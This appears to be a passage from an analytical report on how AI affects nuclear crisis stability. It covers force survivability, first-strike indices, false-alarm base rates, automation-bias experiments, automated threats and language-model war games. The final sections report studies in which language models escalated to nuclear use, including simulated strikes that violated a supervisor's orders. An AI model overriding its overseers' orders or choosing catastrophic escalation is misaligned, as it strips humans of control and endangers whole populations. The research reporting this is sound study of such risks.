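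| Assumption at *p* = 0.99 | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers' fates are independent | 11 | 1 in 100,000 | practically zero |
| Tracking finds all or none | 11 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Tracking finds all or none, and weapons destroy all or none | 11 | 89 in 100 | 11 in 100 |

Shared errors therefore make both extremes more likely without changing the average. In the last row, an attacker would probably destroy all 100 launchers, but would face an 11 per cent chance that all of them survived to retaliate, a risk few leaders would accept. The defender can rely on the reassuring figures in the first row only if it gives its launchers different routes and disguises, so that one mistake or discovery does not affect them all.

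### Whether second-strike capability is eroding

The case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy rests on what AI may do for research as well as on present sensors. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical for one state to build a force able to destroy almost all of another's silos, launchers and submarines, and that small arsenals would be vulnerable first. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's submarines probably could not survive. They are far noisier than American and Russian ones, and China keeps only one of its six on patrol at a time, so an attacker might have to find only that one. CSIS also cites technical studies in which accurate American cruise missiles could threaten China's new silos with conventional warheads. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance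 in the Pacific*, raises a similar concern about American mobile launchers, treating their survival against Chinese surveillance as an open question, although they carry conventional missiles.

The newest detailed study of submarines, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. On land, Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable state could defeat persistent tracking through camouflage, concealment and deception. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the political scientist James Fearon goes further and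 argues that even an AI far more intelligent than people would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

Both positions can be right if American and Russian submarines remain safe while Chinese ones are already exposed. Sanchez is writing about submarine forces that are survivable now, and CSIS does not count China's among them.

The main disagreement is about the pace of research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could deliver a century's technological progress in a decade. If it does, forces predicted to be safe for "decades" might become vulnerable much sooner. But faster research would also help the side hiding its weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from an American foreign-policy institute, describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. The side searching for the weapons also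 has to build and deploy satellites and sensors, which takes longer than designing them and is hard to hide. The evidence so far supports confidence that quiet submarines would survive, but much less confidence in a small force that depends on a few launchers or one patrol.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack long-range bombers and other aircraft at five bases deep inside Russia. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that aircraft were destroyed or damaged at four of the bases. The attack on the fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. The SBU's own count is 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged, a figure that Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* repeats.

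Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack was a rare case of one state damaging part of another's strategic nuclear force. Many reports also called it an AI attack. According to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025), the SBU said that its drones combined autonomous AI algorithms with manual control by operators, and that some lost their signal in flight and switched modes to carry out the mission. That does not by itself show that AI chose any targets, because an autopilot can follow a planned route without recognising anything. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which could keep them on their paths autonomously.

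The evidence for AI in the final approach is weaker. National Security Journal relays a report that Ukraine's military intelligence service, a different agency from the SBU, trained software on hundreds of photographs of Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava. Kateryna Bondar, who researches AI in Ukraine, suggested that the attack combined remote control with AI-assisted targeting. This is plausible because the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukrainian forces had demonstrated drones with machine vision by March 2024. The best-supported account is that people planned the attack and flew many of the drones, an ordinary autopilot helped when communications failed, and image recognition may have helped some drones hit weak points. No public evidence shows how many hits depended on image recognition.

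Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers is a poor test of whether AI can find hidden forces, because the bombers stood in the open at known airfields. It does show that a state can damage nuclear forces with cheap conventional weapons if it can bring them close enough. It also shows how hard a disarming strike would be. The attack failed at one of the five bases. That hardly mattered to Ukraine, which wanted to weaken the bomber fleet, but it would have mattered to an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation, because a whole base was left intact. Ukraine did not target Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

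### The first-strike stability index

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, tried to express the incentive to strike first as a number. He objected that planners compared the outcome of attacking with the outcome of peace, when leaders in a crisis might compare it with the outcome of waiting and being attacked. Kent and David Thaler published their method in *First-Strike Stability* (1989), from the American research organisation RAND. Kent restates the formula in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), also published by RAND.

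A side's cost in a nuclear war is the share of its own people, industry and other assets that it loses, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that it fails to destroy:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

The 0.3 reflects Kent's judgement that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about destroying the other. To get the index, the analyst divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means neither side gains by going first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could strike first at no cost. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan 2001) uses the same product of ratios.

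Suppose states A and B would each destroy 90 per cent of the other's assets in a first strike and 80 per cent in retaliation. Then A learns to track B's launchers, so B's retaliation would destroy only 40 per cent of A's assets.

| Illustrative costs | Before better tracking | After better tracking |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes first | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| A strikes second | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B strikes first | 0.83 | 0.83 |
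| B strikes second | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Index | 0.75 | 0.34 |

The index falls by more than half. As expected, A's ratio drops from 0.86 to 0.45, but B's also drops, from 0.86 to 0.77. Although B's weapons have not improved, B has more reason to strike first because it would now fare worse if it waited.

Kent reasoned that the expected loss from waiting is the loss from going second multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks. If peace brings no loss, striking first is therefore the better choice only when that probability exceeds the ratio. The improvement reduces how sure A would have to be that B was about to attack from 86 per cent to 45 per cent.

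The index leaves out that probability, which depends on how leaders read each other. Kent excluded stress, ambiguous information and mistakes about the enemy's intentions because he believed that nobody could quantify them. The index also relies on the analyst's estimates of the forces, but leaders act on their own, and A's leaders might trust a tracking program that is usually wrong. An analyst who used only expected survivors would get the same index for all three rows of the survival table, even though the chance of a clean disarming strike differs greatly among them. The index covers only two states. When Canavan added a third, strong states gained an incentive to strike weak ones, weak states gained an incentive to pre-empt, and both incentives grew as forces became smaller.

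Kent's comparisons were still useful for testing common assumptions. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that cutting American and Soviet arsenals could reduce stability, because the type and basing of weapons mattered more than their number. For example, a treaty that removed mobile launchers and kept silos could leave fewer weapons but a greater incentive to strike first.

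### Reacting before the capability exists

Governments need years to build launchers and submarines, so they have to plan for the tracking a rival might have by then. Suppose planners in the illustrative state with 100 launchers want 55 to survive. If they think the attacker can locate half, 100 launchers are enough. If they fear it will locate 90 per cent, they need about 290, and at 99 per cent about 505. Fear alone would lead them to order the extra launchers, and the rival would then see a force several times larger. FPRI warned of such arms races in 2020, since a larger arsenal is one way to offset better tracking.

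A state that cannot track its rival's submarines would find it difficult to reassure the rival of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that satellites can photograph a silo under construction, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, and its owner could disguise the code. A state that can track the submarines would want to hide this, because the rival would change its patrols if it knew.

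Dispersing existing forces is quicker than building new ones. Kent concluded that sending submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis is stabilising because it reduces what an attacker could destroy. This holds only if the weapons are harder to find after they leave. Fetter and Sankaran add that a rival that detects the preparations might see a last chance to attack before the launchers scatter. A state can avoid this danger by keeping enough of its force hidden every day, but this requires more crews and maintenance.

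A state that doubts both the size of its arsenal and its ability to hide it may decide to launch on warning. Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. CSIS judges, for example, that China's silos add little to its second-strike capability unless it adopts a mature policy of launching under attack and improves its early warning, for which it had only three satellites in orbit. Fear that a rival can track its forces could also push the minister's government towards launching on warning, and it would then depend far more on the percentage the warning aid gives.

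## Assessing what AI does to warning and decisions in a crisis

A government that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. AI could make that decision more dangerous by adding errors to the warning, shortening the time to think, misleading or overloading the people who decide, or setting off the other side's automated systems. It could also help with each of these problems, for example by catching errors that tired officers miss. The analyst advising the minister must judge which effect is larger.

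### How far to believe an alarm

How much officers should trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as how accurate the warning aid is. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of 10,000 crisis hours, and the aid detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 hours. A million crisis hours would include 100 hours of attack. The aid would detect 99 of them, but it would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

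If engineers cut false alarms to 1 in 100,000 hours, an alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time. A more reliable aid gives fewer false alarms, but officers are more likely to believe each one.

The danger comes from false alarms that officers believe. The table assumes that officers learn from experience, so their chance of believing an alarm equals the share of alarms that are correct. All its numbers are illustrative.

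| False alarm rate | False alarms in a million crisis hours | Chance that an alarm is right | False alarms believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 10,000 | 1% | 98 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 10 | 91% | 9 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 hours to 1 in 1,000 hardly helps, because officers become about nine times as likely to believe each false alarm. Cutting it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes four-fifths of the believed false alarms. A contractor's promise to cut false alarms by nine-tenths therefore doesn't mean the danger will fall as much.

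Greater trust can even outweigh the fall in false alarms. For example, officers might believe only 5 of the poorer aid's 1,000 false alarms if they compare every alarm with the radar, but 9 of the better aid's 10 if they stop checking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns that a military which trusts its warning software completely might reduce the number of officers on watch or remove them all. It gives a reason to doubt this, since militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. But 100,000 hours is more than eleven years, so the minister could not confirm the improved false-alarm rate with a shadow trial of a year or two.

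The percentage on the screen also depends on an assumption about how likely an attack was before the alarm. If an attack is under way in only 1 of 10 million peacetime hours, another illustrative figure, an alarm from the improved aid would be right about 1 per cent of the time. But an aid that engineers had set for a crisis would still show 91 per cent. If officers could adjust the assumption themselves, their fear of an attack would raise the percentage, and they might then mistake the higher percentage for new evidence.

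Soviet officials made a similar mistake with VRYAN, a computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that they fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised its nuclear readiness in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

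AI may also make warning more accurate, since software can compare far more sensor data in a few minutes than officers can. That could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable thought using AI to combine early-warning data might make accidental errors more likely, but that AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data. A shadow trial would give the minister better evidence about her own aid than these expert judgements do.

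### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a Soviet alarm as a malfunction. His decision is the best-known example used to argue that people should check warning systems. It shows that an officer who is free to disbelieve a machine can stop its error from going further.

The Petrov case is much weaker evidence that officers can tell false alarms from real ones. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, because no attack was coming. To assess an officer's judgement, one would also need to know what he would do in a real attack. Nobody knows whether war would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, since his superiors and the Soviet leadership might have doubted the warning too.

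People have also rejected correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The opposite happened in 2003 with the Patriot air-defence system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in which faulty automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, in an organisation that routinely relied on the automated settings. A human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Experiments can measure how often each happens, at least in simple tasks.

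### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether the aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

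After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people over-reliant on it and that more knowledge corrects this. But these percentages are not error rates, because someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice is using AI well. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is more useful. Among people who had done badly when practising the task, that share was about half for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent for those with a great deal.

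In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12 per cent) and the civilians 18 per cent (15 to 21 per cent). These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

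The article also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. It reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups. This count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so it is a poor measure of distrust of machines.

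Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. A new survey of civilians would show whether the difference in timing explains the result.

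The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although it is sensible to pay attention to testing in general. If the minister tells her officers that the aid has passed its trials, they may become more willing to accept its false alarms as well as its true ones.

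These figures don't show how often the minister's officers would believe a false alarm. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a good warning aid would hardly ever give a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who had watched the aid perform well for years might therefore do worse than the cadets. On the other hand, people tend to trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, and the stakes of a nuclear warning are extremely high. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Tests with her own officers would give the minister a better estimate if they ran for several months and testers occasionally inserted a false alarm or hid a real signal.

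### Overload and the choice of options

The head of government will usually see a summary and a list of possible responses, not the raw data or the aid's screen. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help to cause such a war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

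Too much information is a danger because a leader may not have time to read it all. If she has ten minutes and each report takes one minute, she can read only ten reports. If she receives sixty, what she knows depends largely on how the software ranks them. Software could also relieve the overload by summarising all sixty on one page, but she would then depend on the summary to include the one report in which a radar crew doubted its own reading.

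The options a leader compares also affect the choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that people who oppose nuclear weapons become more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rises. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may support it as a "lesser evil" if the alternative is an attack that kills millions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that leave out creative solutions. If a program offers three nuclear strikes of different sizes, the smallest will look moderate. If the program always included the option of waiting, with an estimate of what forces would survive, even the smallest strike might look extreme. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends decision aids that account for the limits of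 human thinking, along with training and institutional safeguards.

Promises to keep a human "in the loop" may not cover any of this. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks whether the phrase applies only to the launch decision or also to the assessment of warning data, and what it would mean if a president learned about a crisis only from screens that a language model controlled. The American commitment, which Hays (2026) quotes in *On the Precipice*, covers all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", so it appears to include warning. But it does not specify how much the human has to do, so an officer who clicks "accept" two seconds after an alarm appears is arguably in the loop.

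### Time gained and time lost

How soon the missiles arrive partly determines whether the minutes that AI saves would help a leader. Suppose a rival's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, satellites need 1 minute to detect the launch, officers need 6 minutes to assess it, and a launch order takes 8 minutes to reach the crews and be carried out. The head of government then has 15 minutes to decide. If an AI warning aid shortens the assessment to 2 minutes, she has 19.

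Now suppose the missiles come from a submarine close to the coast and take 12 minutes. Detection, assessment and launch would take 15 minutes without the aid, so the government would have to wait out the attack. With the aid they would take 11 minutes, leaving the head of government 1 minute to decide. The aid has made launch on warning possible, but nobody could make that decision well in 1 minute. Whether faster analysis helps therefore depends on what the government does with the time. If it rules out launching on warning against short-range attacks, the aid can only give the head of government more time to decide.

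According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, leaders may also fear that AI-assisted conventional forces could defeat them before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or delegate launch authority to commanders beforehand. People under time pressure also rely more on quick intuition than on slow deliberation, a distinction the article takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The article also gives the counterargument that nuclear plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. This is reassuring only if conventional attacks leave nuclear command alone, and the article accepts that sharing command systems with conventional forces could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war.

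Delay can prevent escalation. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that diplomats and others working through human channels make governments move more slowly and with more restraint. During a delay, a second radar reading can come in, or the other government can explain what it is doing. The minister should ask which delays the aid would remove. It is probably harmless to remove the minutes an officer spends matching satellite and radar tracks by hand, but not the telephone call in which a second officer questions the first.

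### When two automated systems react to each other

A test of one side's software normally uses fixed inputs, but in a crisis the inputs would include the other side's reactions. Suppose states A and B each have a program that recommends a level of alert. If A raises its alert level, B's program treats this as a sign of danger and recommends a higher alert for B, which A's program then treats the same way. If both governments follow the recommendations, a single error could lead them to keep raising their alert levels in response to each other.

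Whether the spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let A raise its alert by *a* times B's last increase, and let B raise its alert by *b* times A's. If a false signal first raises A's alert by 10 points, the later rounds add 10*ab*, then 10(*ab*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. As long as *ab* is less than 1, A's total increase approaches

10 / (1 − *ab*)

With the illustrative values *a* = *b* = 0.5, A's alert rises by about 13 points and then settles. With *a* = *b* = 0.9, it rises by about 53. If *ab* is 1 or more, the increases continue until someone intervenes or the alert reaches its highest level.

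One state can therefore stop a spiral by itself. If B overreacts, with *b* = 1.5, A can keep the product below 1 by choosing *a* = 0.5. Automation could make a crisis safer in this way, because engineers can limit how strongly a program reacts in situations where frightened officers might overreact. But A would have to know roughly how strongly B's system reacts, and B has good reasons to keep that secret.

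The usual real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that automated trading systems erased about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, which would not be possible after a nuclear strike. The comparison is imperfect, because trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, while known nuclear forces require people to act at several steps. It fits better if those people have come to approve whatever the software recommends. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For alert levels, a firebreak could be a simple rule that no program may recommend a second increase until an officer has found out what caused the first.

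### Cyber intrusion into command networks

Many parts of American nuclear command and control used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Hays expects this to bring gains in speed and resilience but also new vulnerabilities, especially to cyber and electronic attack. Nuclear command has to guarantee that legitimate orders get through and that no launch happens unless someone with authority intends it. An intruder could threaten the first by blocking communications and the second with a false warning or a forged order. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the intruder might be a third state or a non-state group trying to start a nuclear war between its enemies.

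Disconnecting a network from the internet is not enough to protect it. American and Israeli operators got the Stuxnet program into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility even though its systems were isolated in this way.

An intrusion can be dangerous even if it does no damage. Suppose B finds A's software inside its command network during a crisis. A may only be listening, but B cannot easily rule out that A is preparing to disable the network just before an attack. B then has a reason to disperse its forces, delegate authority or strike while its orders still get through, so A's spying could cause inadvertent escalation.

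War games give some idea of whether decision-makers would use such access. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network did so in a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. That share is worrying, but showing that the cyber weapon caused the launches would require comparing these groups with otherwise identical groups that lacked it.

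Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before an intruder does. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems. It seems the clearest case in which AI could improve crisis stability, because it reduces the chance of a forged warning without speeding up any decision to launch. The defender still has to control the tool carefully, because software that maps a command network's weaknesses would be very valuable to a spy.

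The warning aid would be another target, since an intruder could use it to produce a false alarm without tampering with a satellite or radar. The minister can limit this danger by keeping the original sensor displays available on separate equipment, so that officers can see when the aid and the sensors disagree.

### Automated threats

Loss of human control can be an unwanted result of using AI, but a government might also give up control on purpose to make a nuclear threat more believable. The reasoning goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling and the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

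A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is similarly hard to make credible, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The threatened state may expect the leader to back down, but a computer instructed to launch would not reconsider. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a state could also use automation offensively, for instance to keep others from defending a country it had invaded.

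They tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents first read a warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one with an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

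The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for the one that left the decision to Putin. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia was also higher for the automated threat, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent. In the second experiment, with about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

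The participants in the third experiment, in October 2024, were 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both explicit threats, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

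Much of the effect on the politicians came from making the threat explicit. On a seven-point scale of how strongly they opposed defying Russia, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18. A government could therefore get most of this effect while keeping control of its weapons.

These results matter for crisis stability because the human veto that weakens a threat also stops a false alarm from causing a launch. Suppose a launch system without a human check averages one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm, and so of an accidental launch, would be about 51 per cent. At one per 100,000 hours it would be 0.7 per cent, which is still a very high risk to accept for a somewhat more persuasive threat. If both sides automated their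 threats, each side's safety would also depend on the other's error rate.

The public in the first experiment recognised part of this danger, putting the chance of a mistaken Russian launch more than 13 points higher under automation. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference, perhaps because they assumed a government would test such a system thoroughly.

The surveys cannot show that automated threats would work in a real crisis. Respondents risked nothing, considered one scenario, and could not negotiate or make a counter-threat. Most members of Parliament would not take part in the actual decision. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real opponent would struggle to confirm this and might suspect a secret override, which the threatening state would have strong reasons to keep.

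The surveys also did not ask whether leaders would want such a system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also by Horowitz, points out that leaders usually try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation and that militaries want full control of their most destructive weapons. It predicts that states will take more dangerous risks with AI if they doubt their second-strike capability. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike might accept automation that a more secure government would reject.

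## Using war games and tests of language models as evidence

The British politicians who judged an automated Russian threat answered questions about a single moment and could not react to what Russia did next. Players in a war game can react. They take the roles of governments or commanders in an invented crisis, choose their moves, and hear the results from umpires before moving again. Researchers now also give these roles to language models, and press reports have said that the models nearly always resort to nuclear weapons. An assessor has to decide how much can be learned about a real crisis from such results.

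### What a war game can supply

Proud Prophet, an American war game held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped shift American policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game could have this effect because it only had to show that leaders might lose control of a war, not how often they would.

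War games are good at finding such pathways. A planner who writes a scenario alone has to imagine the opponent's moves, but in a game those moves are made by another person who is trying to win. Games also show how people reach decisions, including, as Panda and Reddie (2026) mention in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, what intelligence a player chooses to disregard. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion after the game essential because players then explain their reasoning. If the minister's officers played through a crisis with the warning aid, one of them might admit afterwards that she stopped looking at the radar once the screen showed more than 80 per cent, which testing the software alone would never reveal.

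A war game cannot show how probable war is, because its designers choose the crisis. Suppose that half of all plays end in nuclear use and that real leaders would behave as the players did. The chance of such a crisis leading to nuclear use is then 5 per cent per decade if the crisis occurs in one decade out of ten, but 0.05 per cent if it occurs in one decade out of a thousand. Playing the game more times would not show how often such crises occur.

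Real leaders also behave differently from players. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias towards action. They also found that most of the supposedly analytic war games they reviewed had too few controls to support statistical conclusions.

Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable. If two similar groups of officers play the same crisis and only one group has the warning aid, a difference in how often they recommend a launch is evidence of the aid's effect. This holds even if both groups are more warlike than they would be on duty.

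### The first games between language models

A language model can play hundreds of games in hours, while teams of people might need months for a few dozen. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented nations, with one model playing all of them in each game. On each of 14 days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

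*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models made different decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same prompt again. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually answers.

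Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models. Some simulations included nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

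In each turn a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models received only descriptions of the steps, without numbers. Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear signal or anything stronger, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with an action up to three steps higher, and it told only that side about the replacement.

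At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached a given step or higher.

| Model | Nuclear signal | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
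| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are probably somewhat too high. On Payne's ladder, two steps above tactical use are only threats of strategic attack, so a model could be counted in the "tactical use" column without using a nuclear weapon. Three times in the tournament, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

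The last column is also misleading, because it includes outcomes the models didn't choose. Models reached strategic nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions that accidents then escalated to strategic nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, counts 46 accidents in the tournament and objects that they could only escalate, and that Payne's totals treat them as the models' own behaviour. Both objections are sound, and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent should be zero if the table is meant to show what the model chose.

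Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

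Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, the model reached the step for tactical use in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that step in all eight appearances and won 75 per cent of the time. If deadlines made no difference to how often the model reached that step, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

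Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the deadline may not be the whole cause. The games with deadlines also used more frightening scenarios. In one, both sides were told that an enemy nuclear strike might be hours away and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

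Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked language models many separate questions instead of running long games. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The rest concern arms control and decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons or how to stop other states from getting them. The team varied which state makes the decision and added sentences to the text, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

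In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

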